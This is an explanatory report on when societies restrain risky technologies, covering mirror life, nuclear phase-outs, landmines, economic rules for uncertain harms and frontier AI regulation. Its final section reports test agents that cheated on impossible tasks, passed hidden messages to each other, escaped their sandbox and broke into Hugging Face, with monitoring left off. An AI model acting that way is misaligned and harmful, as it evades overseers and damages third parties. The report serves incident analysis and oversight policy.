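Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated, because a mirror bacterium might starve in a world where most food has the wrong handedness. Nobody can test this without creating a mirror bacterium, which is what the scientists want to avoid. Opponents of geoengineering rely on a similar lack of evidence, but researchers could have learned something from a balloon carrying two kilograms of dust, at almost no risk.

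Giving up mirror life would sacrifice little at present. The most promising use of mirror molecules is in drugs that the body would break down more slowly than ordinary ones, and chemists can make those without a living cell. But scientists disagree about how far research should go. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much cheaper but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror enzymes, has argued that restrictions aimed at a still-remote organism should not hold up useful molecular research.

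Maas observes that restraint was easier when developing a technology took many steps with no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI meets these conditions less well. Mirror life only partly meets the first, because a mirror ribosome, one of the steps towards it, might be very profitable. If companies invest in one, the scientists' agreement will be much harder to keep than it has been in its first two years.

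### The return to nuclear power

Several countries that gave up nuclear power have changed their minds or begun to. A change in the law is the easy part.

| Country | Latest decision | State of the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 | Two of seven running |
| Italy | Parliament passed a framework law in September 2026 | None running since 1990, none authorised |
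| Switzerland | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the building ban; voters decide in February 2027 | Four running, no firm plans for more |
| Taiwan | Voters rejected the nuclear-free policy in November 2026 | None running, one plant preparing to restart |
| Spain | Parties that want to repeal the closure plan won the November 2026 election | All seven running |
| Germany | The government regrets the closures | None running, owners dismantling them |

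Belgium's parliament voted by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to scrap a 2003 law that required the country's reactors to close and banned new ones, according to The Standard's *Belgium parliament votes to ditch nuclear power phase-out*. Yet two more reactors closed in the months after the vote, because only the two newest had been prepared for longer operation. The government began talks about extending those two in 2022, and the owner then had to submit safety studies and shut each one for an overhaul. Both were running again by October 2025.

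The Belgian state now wants to buy all seven reactors from the French company Engie. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors* reports that dismantling stopped when talks began in April 2026, weeks before workers were due to remove important control equipment from one of the reactors most likely to restart. Restarting the closed reactors could cost €3–4 billion, according to *Le Monde*, cited in Erkul Dayanc's *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (2026). By November the two sides had twice postponed their deadline for an outline agreement, most recently to 12 December, and still disagreed on the price, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

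Italy's government has yet to write the detailed rules for a return to nuclear power, and the country still has no permanent store for the waste from the reactors it closed decades ago. It is hoping for small modular reactors, which a factory would build in sections. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives an industry estimate of $3.5–7 billion for a 300-megawatt reactor. That is roughly $12,000–23,000 per kilowatt, and the notoriously expensive Vogtle reactors in Georgia are near the bottom of that range. Michele Governatori, of the energy think tank ECCO, expects it to become clear once the new rules are in place that few private investors are interested.

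In 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear reactors but let existing ones run for as long as they were safe (Swissinfo, *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*). Parliament has now voted to lift the ban, but opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a popular vote (Swissinfo, *Swiss referendum against new nuclear power stations submitted in Bern*). The vote is on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation in February*).

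Even if voters agree, no new Swiss plant is likely to open before the mid-2040s. Michel (2026) reports in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again* that the utility Alpiq has ruled out building one under present conditions. Its competitor Axpo says a single company could bear the financial risk only if the state took on most of it, and expects no new plant before 2050. Axpo also refuses to build the first small reactor of its kind and wants another company to show that such reactors are profitable. Supporters of repeal can answer that they only want to keep the option open in case reactors get cheaper. That is reasonable, but it won't supply the electricity Switzerland will need when its four old reactors close.

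Taiwan is in a better position because it closed its last plant recently and kept it largely intact. The nuclear regulator approved a plan for restarting it in September 2026, though further safety checks remain, according to ABC Color's *El Gobierno taiwanés pide "debate racional" con oposición* (2026). The referendum doesn't oblige anyone to restart a reactor. Business Standard's *Taiwan votes to end nuclear-free policy, opening door to nuclear power use* (2026) reports that the cabinet still insists on guaranteed safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus. A government that dislikes nuclear power could delay a restart for years over the waste condition alone.

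Taiwanese voters had already rejected the nuclear phase-out in a 2018 referendum, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan Votes In Favor Of Return To Nuclear Energy* (2026), but the government kept closing reactors as their licences expired. The 2026 vote to return to nuclear energy is less decisive than it looks. About 7.4 million people, or 37% of the electorate, voted in favour, and local elections on the same day brought many of them to the polls. In August 2025, when there were no local elections, only about 30% of voters took part in a referendum on restarting a nuclear plant, according to Swissinfo's *Taiwan*.

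Spain may reverse its decision to end nuclear power before it has closed any reactors under the plan. Conservative parties won the general election in late November 2026, although the campaign was mostly about other subjects, according to Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). The People's Party and Vox, which may govern together, had both promised to repeal the closure plan, according to Europa Press' *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto* (2026). The outgoing government had already let the two reactors at Almaraz run until June 2030 instead of closing them in 2027 and 2028. It cited volatile gas prices but kept its plan to end nuclear power by 2035, according to News' *Spain extends operations at Almaraz nuclear plant until 2030* (2026). Keeping a working plant open costs far less than replacing it, so a Spanish reversal would probably have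 the quickest effect of all.

Germany's government has expressed regret over the nuclear phase-out and called for a reassessment of nuclear policy, according to Mondaq. But the companies that owned the reactors have been dismantling them and have shown no wish to return to nuclear power. In October 2025, workers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once one of the country's largest nuclear plants. Even if parliament repealed the phase-out quickly, Germany would get no nuclear electricity from the repeal for many years.

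Austria has kept its ban on nuclear power. It finished a plant at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters decided by a margin of less than one percentage point against starting it. The ban later became part of the constitution and still has broad support. Austria gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, so it had a much better substitute than Italy or Taiwan, though it also imports power from countries with reactors.

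### Landmines

The treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that a ban can lose members after decades of success. Governments signed it in 1997 because mines stay in the ground after a war and mostly kill civilians. More than 160 countries joined and destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty requires no routine inspections, but the use of mines is hard to hide once they injure people, and campaigners publish a yearly record of who uses them.

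Russia used mines heavily after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. They argued that mines could slow an invading army and that they should not give up a weapon their likely enemy was using. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines, which it would now have to replace. Ukraine also tried to suspend its membership, although the treaty doesn't allow a country to leave during a war.

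Critics reply that mines delay a modern army only briefly and will endanger farmers and children for decades. The five governments promised to mark and record any minefields, which would reduce that danger but not remove it. Most other members still lose little by giving up mines because nobody is threatening to invade them. The number of members is therefore weak evidence of whether the ban lasts where mines would be most useful.

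### Which bans last

The table compares the cases. The last column describes the situation at the end of 2026.

| Technology | Substitute | Ease of detecting a breach | Gain from breaking the ban | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Fertility treatment, donors | Low | Small | No confirmed case |
| Heritable gene editing | Embryo testing | Low | Small, but may grow | Three known children, growing commercial interest |
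| Solar geoengineering | Emission cuts, which work slowly | High for a large deployment | Large, but shared with other countries | No large deployment, research norm weakening |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very low | Disputed | Secret Soviet programme, no large-scale use |
| Mirror life | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Probably low | Small so far | Nobody has built it, but the agreement is very recent |
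| Nuclear power | Fossil fuels, imports, renewables | Very high | Large when energy is scarce | Several reversals, Austria's ban intact |
| Anti-personnel mines | Other defensive weapons | High once armies lay them | Large for a country that fears invasion | Five withdrawals |

Bans in these cases lasted when the people who could break them had little to gain, usually because they had a good substitute. Cloning, Austrian nuclear power and the chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol fit this pattern. Bans weakened when people had more to gain from the technology. Finland's army wanted mines once Russia had shown it would invade a neighbour, and governments reconsidered nuclear reactors when gas became expensive and data centres needed more power.

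Detection matters less to whether a ban or phase-out lasts than one might expect. Human cloning would be easy to hide for a while, yet nobody is known to have succeeded, because almost nobody wants to. Nuclear plants are impossible to hide, but the countries returning to nuclear power are changing their own laws, so they have no reason to hide them. Detection helps most when somebody has a strong motive to cheat and would suffer if caught. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that somebody was producing a banned ozone-destroying chemical, and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions dropped sharply within about two years. Nobody could have traced Soviet anthrax this way before it leaked.

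A decision to give up a technology is also more likely to last when would-be builders depend on a few people who can refuse them. A scientist who wants to edit embryos needs a clinic, colleagues and a journal, and a balloon experiment needs a launch site. He Jiankui got around this by lying to some of these people, and start-ups with private money may need fewer of them. A law helps because officials can use it to punish someone who no longer cares what colleagues think. But the next parliament can repeal that law, and then how much of the old industry survives matters more than the statute. Spain could reverse its nuclear phase-out cheaply, whereas Germany would need new plants and new specialists.

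These conditions are partly a product of hindsight. Once a ban has failed, it is easy to say that it failed because the gain was large, and seven cases are too few for a proper test. Predicting what happens next would be a better test. If the gain matters most, we would expect the norm against heritable editing to weaken as editing becomes safer, even if no law changes. We would also expect more countries near Russia to leave the mine treaty if the threat grows, while countries elsewhere stay in.

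The more damage one breach can do, the better a ban must also work. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built. For example, two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one. A ban on such a technology can do a lot of good even if some people break it. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and the norm against heritable editing survived. A single mirror bacterium might reproduce and spread around the world, so a ban that worked only as well as the one on heritable editing would not be enough.

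## Choosing when the harm is uncertain

Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would spread around the world or starve, and the only way to find out is to build one. Governments face milder versions of this problem with most new technologies. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding before anyone knows how bad the harm is, and a hypothetical example shows how these rules differ. Suppose people can use a technology for two periods, and it brings $10 billion in benefits in each. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it in the second period also does $80 billion in damage. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

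### Expected costs and benefits

A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the only choice is between using the technology in both periods and never using it, using it brings 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 16 (20% of 80). The expected net benefit is 4, so using it is the better choice under this rule. The break-even calculation for Germany's reactors worked the same way.

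This method counts the harm done by a substitute, and unlike ALARA, it shows a regulator when to stop adding precautions. But someone has to estimate the probability of danger. In the example, the technology is not worth having if that probability is above 25%, and few experts can tell 20% from 30% for something new. People with money at stake will also argue for a number that suits them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an argument by Donald Ludwig and two colleagues that because nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure always favors an optimistic estimate, and fleets take too many.

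The method also treats a 20% chance of losing 80 as equal to a certain loss of 16. That suits an insurer with thousands of policies but is less obviously right for a country that makes the decision only once.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Governments adopted a version limited to cost-effective measures in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The weak form rules out the tobacco industry's tactic of calling for more studies, but it doesn't specify how much precaution to take. In the strong form, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so if we can't rule out a serious harm, we must take serious measures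 to prevent it. Following the strong form would mean refusing the technology in the example.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it requires a government to close a nuclear reactor because it might melt down, but also to keep it open because the coal plant that replaces it might kill hundreds of people a year. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, especially new and dramatic ones, and overlook the rest.

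The philosopher Daniel Steel replied that a precaution must pass the same test as the danger it is meant to prevent. If weak evidence of a serious harm is enough to reject reactors, it is also enough to reject whatever replaces them. Under this version of the principle, a government could replace reactors with wind farms but not with coal. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it requires comparing the harms on both sides, which brings the principle much closer to cost-benefit analysis.

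The philosopher Jeroen Hopster points out that even people who disagree about the precautionary principle accept that it applies only to threats that are realistic possibilities. He would use the principle only where cost-benefit analysis doesn't give an answer. A different approach is to treat it as a rule about evidence, under which nobody may call a technology safe until it has passed a demanding test. American drug law works roughly this way, and it delays some useful drugs as a result.

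### Avoiding the worst outcome

A more exact rule, called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, using the technology in both periods could end in a net loss of 60, while never using it can't lose anything, so someone following maximin would never use it. They would make the same choice if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is absurd as a general policy.

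The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is reasonable only under certain conditions. He took three from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that all the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

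Mirror life fits these conditions well. Nobody can credibly estimate the risk, chemists can make most of the useful molecules without a living cell, and the worst outcome is a global catastrophe. The main dispute is whether that outcome is realistic. Nuclear power fits the conditions badly, because people care a great deal about electricity and the alternatives can also do terrible harm.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the central environmental cases. It argues that a collection of precautions from navigation does better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. For example, a ship's crew may post a lookout and keep well clear of the rocks, but neither measure is a stronger version of the other. This is a fair objection to a single principle, though Gardiner's conditions remain a useful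 test of when to ignore probabilities.

Buchak proposes a compromise that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. In the example, the worst result of using the technology permanently is −60, and there is an 80% chance that the result will be 80 points better. An ordinary expected-value calculation adds 80% of this improvement to the worst result, which gives 4. A cautious person might add only 64% of it (0.8 squared), which gives −8.8, and reject permanent use. The same person would accept it if the benefits were large enough.

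She thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that we should be especially careful when we gamble with other people's lives. If we don't know how much risk they would accept, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This supports expensive measures against even a fairly small chance of climate disaster, since the people who would suffer have not been born. But our caution can also deny future people benefits, and some of them would have preferred the gamble.

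Attitudes to risk matter less when a gamble is repeated. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a sure $4. A cautious person might take the $4 once, but over a thousand flips the gamble will almost certainly average close to $5 per flip, so nearly everyone would choose it. A drug regulator who makes hundreds of similar decisions can therefore rely on averages more than a government can when it decides about a single technology that could do irreparable harm.

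Better estimates would not necessarily remove the case for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to focus on bad outcomes. The first is that we don't trust our probabilities. The second is that bad outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are exact. The article argues that the second is the better basis for the precautionary principle.

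### The value of waiting

A government can also wait before deciding whether to use a technology or abandon it for good. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues waiting when a decision can't be undone. Waiting to dam a valley, for example, leaves time to learn how precious the valley is before it is lost for good, and the dam can still be built later. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value.

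The table shows what each choice in the example is worth. A small trial means using the technology at one-tenth of full scale in the first period, which is assumed to be enough to reveal the danger.

| Choice in the first period | If harmless | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start fully, can withdraw later | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Start fully, cannot withdraw | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait until the truth is known | 10 | 0 | 8 |
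| Small trial, can withdraw later | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| Small trial, cannot withdraw | 11 | −6 | 7.6 |

If people can withdraw the technology, they should start using it at once. They get a benefit of 10 in the first period and an 80% chance of 10 more in the second, for an expected total of 18, and they can stop in time if it turns out to be dangerous. Waiting is worth only 8, because it gives up the first period's benefit without preventing any harm. If they can't withdraw the technology, waiting is still worth 8 but starting is worth only 4, so they should wait.

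The general rule follows from writing p for the probability of danger, H for the damage and b for the benefit in each period. Starting permanently is worth 2b − pH, and waiting is worth (1 − p)b. Waiting is better when (1 − p)b > 2b − pH, which simplifies to:

p(H − b) > b

The right-hand side is the benefit people give up in the first period. The left-hand side is what they expect to save in the second, counting the damage they avoid minus the benefit they lose with it. In the example, 0.2 × 70 = 14, which is more than 10. Waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 14%. Between 14% and 25%, an analyst who compares only permanent use with no use at all will wrongly recommend starting.

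The argument depends on people learning something while they wait. If only use can reveal the danger, they will know no more in the second period than in the first. Using the technology in that period has an expected value of 10 − 16 = −6, so they will not start, and waiting is worth nothing. Starting permanently is now better than waiting because it is worth 4, and a small trial is better still because it is worth 7.6 even if they can't withdraw it. This is the strongest reason to object when opponents of geoengineering block even tiny experiments.

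The ability to withdraw is worth 14 in the example, the difference between 18 and 4. The Oman Observer commentary *The right way to regulate AI* (2024) calls the choice between AI and no AI a false dilemma and recommends small experiments and ways to make adoption more reversible. Abandoning a technology can also be hard to reverse once its owners start dismantling it, as they have in Germany.

### When society learns by waiting

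Two groups of economists have applied this reasoning to AI and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage the disaster does. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, however few industries have adopted the technology.

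The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous industries. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, at a random time that averages 20 years away. If it happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

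People may be slower to adopt a technology that brings faster growth, because faster growth also increases the damage from a disaster and makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters relatively little. This mostly delays dangerous uses. By the paper's formula, faster growth would bring the switch in the least dangerous industry forward from about year 18 to year 9, but delay it in the most dangerous from about year 43 to year 59. If the damage from the technology is smaller than its benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption in every industry.

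The wait is long partly because the two technologies are equally productive at first, so early delay loses no output. The crucial assumption, however, is that people learn about the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more or increase the risk.

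Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but a single tax for all industries can't change the order in which they adopt. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy, so it would adopt the technology early despite the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough, while letting the others choose freely.

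### When society learns by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods, like the example, but a harmful technology does damage in both periods.

If people can reverse adoption, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. Suppose the benefit is 10 a period and the possible damage is 80. If people had no way to learn, they should refuse the technology whenever the chance of harm exceeded 12.5%. If full use in the first period revealed whether the technology was harmful, they should accept a chance of up to about 22%, because the expected gain from an informed choice in the second period would outweigh the expected loss in the first. The table shows how the chance to learn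 changes the best level of use in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more.

| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, pessimists may start small |
| From tests or with time | No change | Optimists should slow down, pessimists should not change |

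Gans's assumption also weakens the case for small trials. The trial in the earlier example was worth 9 because one-tenth of full use was certain to reveal the danger. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of danger only from 20% to about 18%. That is still too high to justify full use, so the trial would be worth only the 1 it earns in the first period. A trial has to be large enough, and monitored closely enough, for its results to change the decision.

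He thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour only after everyone uses it. The experiments in which individuals left Facebook while their friends stayed had the same limitation. Both models are right about some harms, so a government should ask whether it could learn about each harm without widespread use of the technology.

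### Growth against extinction

Neither model includes the possibility that a technology kills everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. People choose when to stop using AI.

In Jones's model, people should stop running AI when another year's growth is worth no more than the lives they expect to lose. He writes this as v = g/δ, where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If growth is 10% a year and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so people should run AI until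 they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so they should not start.

How long v takes to rise depends on how much people value becoming richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The table shows the best policy when δ is 1%.

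| Value of γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The result depends heavily on this assumption. With γ at 2 and well-being today scored at 6, even infinite consumption would raise well-being only to 7. In a second model, where people face the whole risk at once, Jones finds that infinite wealth would justify at most a 7% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

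The limits are much higher if AI also makes people live longer. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, Jones finds that people should accept a one-time risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also doubled life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90% if AI lengthens everyone's life.

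Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and he presents the models as a way to see what matters rather than as advice. The models omit the best argument for delay, which is that people might make AI safer in the meantime. If a few years' work could halve the risk, people could have most of the benefits with much less danger. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

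### Taxes, limits and very large losses

A government that decides to restrain a technology still has to choose how. The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with fixed limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax sets the price of doing harm but leaves the amount uncertain, because the regulator doesn't know how much it will cost companies to cut back. A limit sets the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. In simplified notation, his result is:

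advantage of a tax = V(C − D) / 2C²

V measures how uncertain the regulator is about costs. C is how quickly the cost of cutting one more unit rises as companies cut more, and D is how quickly the damage from one more unit rises as the total grows. A tax is better if C is larger than D, and a limit is better if D is larger. If the linear no-threshold model is right, each additional unit of radiation dose does the same harm, so D is zero and a price such as the NRC's $5,200 per person-rem makes sense. When a small excess could cause a catastrophe, D is very large and a strict limit is safer.

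In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a limit in a different way. In their model, a firm learns about a technology by using it and by waiting, and it can't reverse what it has done. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to harm or too much to success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how distorted the firm's aims are, and wants a policy that works as well as possible whatever the firm's knowledge and aims turn out to be.

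The best policy for this purpose is a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A firm that stays below the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also protects the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under somewhat narrower assumptions, only this policy both offers the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. The argument assumes that firms want to scale up too fast, since a cap cannot correct a firm that is too cautious. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's scale.

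Weitzman's work on climate change, published in 2009, deals with losses that have no clear upper limit. For some hazards, the chance of a loss larger than x falls slowly as x grows:

chance of a loss larger than x = 1/x^a

Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Suppose x is in millions of dollars, the loss is at least $1 million, and a is 1. Then the chance of losing more than $10 million is one in ten, and the chance of losing more than $1 trillion is one in a million. The expected loss is about $7.9 million if society can't lose more than $1 billion, about $14.8 million if the limit is $1 trillion, and infinite if there is no limit. The expected loss therefore depends on extreme cases that nobody has observed. The German calculation had the same problem, because its verdict on the closures depended on the cost of the worst accident.

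Weitzman showed that the problem can arise even when a is larger than 1, because losses hurt more as people get poorer. William Nordhaus replied that an infinite expected loss requires special assumptions, including that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. In practice, people accept such a chance when they cross busy roads. Weitzman's reasoning would also justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and pandemics, a problem that resembles Sunstein's objection to strong precaution. Weitzman himself took his result as a reason to distrust precise cost-benefit figures for catastrophes, a more modest conclusion that is hard to dispute.

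### Which risks societies have managed well

All these rules assume that a government can carry out whatever it decides. Parson looks back over about forty years and describes three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found harder to manage.

| Kind of risk | Example | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Easier: new technology, familiar harm | Pollutants from a new engine | Scientists could measure the pollutants and already understood their effects |
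| Easier: complex systems with rare disasters | Reactors, airliners | Few operators, many layers of protection |
| Easier: dangerous research | Gene splicing | Public funding, a small scientific community |
| Harder: newly discovered way of doing harm | CFCs and the ozone layer | The industry was already large when scientists found the problem |
| Harder: harm that depends on behaviour | Smartphones and driving | Rules had to reach millions of users |
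| Harder: loosely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology | One name covered many different activities |

A new technology is not always harder to control than an old one. A new engine may emit gases that chemists have studied for a century, whereas CFCs had been in refrigerators for about forty years before anyone suspected them of destroying ozone. When scientists discover a new kind of harm, they disagree in good faith at first, and companies that profit from the product add their own objections. Changes in behaviour can also undo part of a technical fix. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved.

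The record for dangerous research is the hardest to judge. Some physicists worried that new particle accelerators might set off a reaction that destroyed the earth, and American officials stopped funding certain experiments with flu viruses in 2014 while experts assessed the danger. The accelerators ran without disaster, and officials allowed funding for the virus work again in 2017 under tighter review. But we would almost certainly have seen the same result even if the chance of a catastrophe had been one in a thousand.

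Parson expects the harder kinds of risk to become more common, partly because powerful tools are becoming cheap, such as gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. He thinks governments will sometimes have to restrict research or particular uses before they understand the danger well, and should let experts speculate in a disciplined way about how people might want to use a new capability. He would give technical agencies more power to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn, but admits that this makes decisions less democratic.

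## Regulating AI as it is developed

Parson advises acting before a danger is well understood, then adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. Companies and governments are trying roughly this with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and several new laws require them to report serious incidents. The aim is much the same as in aviation, where investigators trace a failure to its cause and regulators change the rules.

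In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's computer systems during a test. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Nobody was hurt, so developers and governments had a chance to learn from the failure before a worse one happened.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

The largest developers have written safety frameworks, in which they state what abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for skill at cyberattacks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, roughly one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, also needs them during development.

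The company tests how capable a model is by giving it difficult tasks. It switches off some of the protections that customers' versions have, because a model's refusal to attack a program reveals little about whether it could. The company then describes the results in a system card, a document it publishes when it releases the model.

These thresholds affect what companies do. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level, and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself. Aircraft makers also test their own designs, but the FAA sets the standard and can refuse a certificate.

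Governments also do some testing. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its experts combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and took over a user's session in about half of their attempts. The arrangement works well when both sides are willing, but it depends on voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains.

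A more important gap is that a model can do harm long before its system card appears. Companies publish the cards at release or sometimes later, as when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before its card. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no card was due.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but some of their tasks turned out to be impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR,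 a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
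| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses its role |

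OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the attack. The late May observation did not reach the people who handled the July alert in a form that made its importance clear. A warning had also failed to reach the right people before the accident at Three Mile Island. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

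OpenAI already used automated monitors to check the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work. These monitors might have stopped the attack, but the company had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident.

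Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to the police, and OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's response was the only step after the attack that didn't depend on OpenAI, and it required a victim with unusual expertise in AI. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which many of those organisations may not have noticed.

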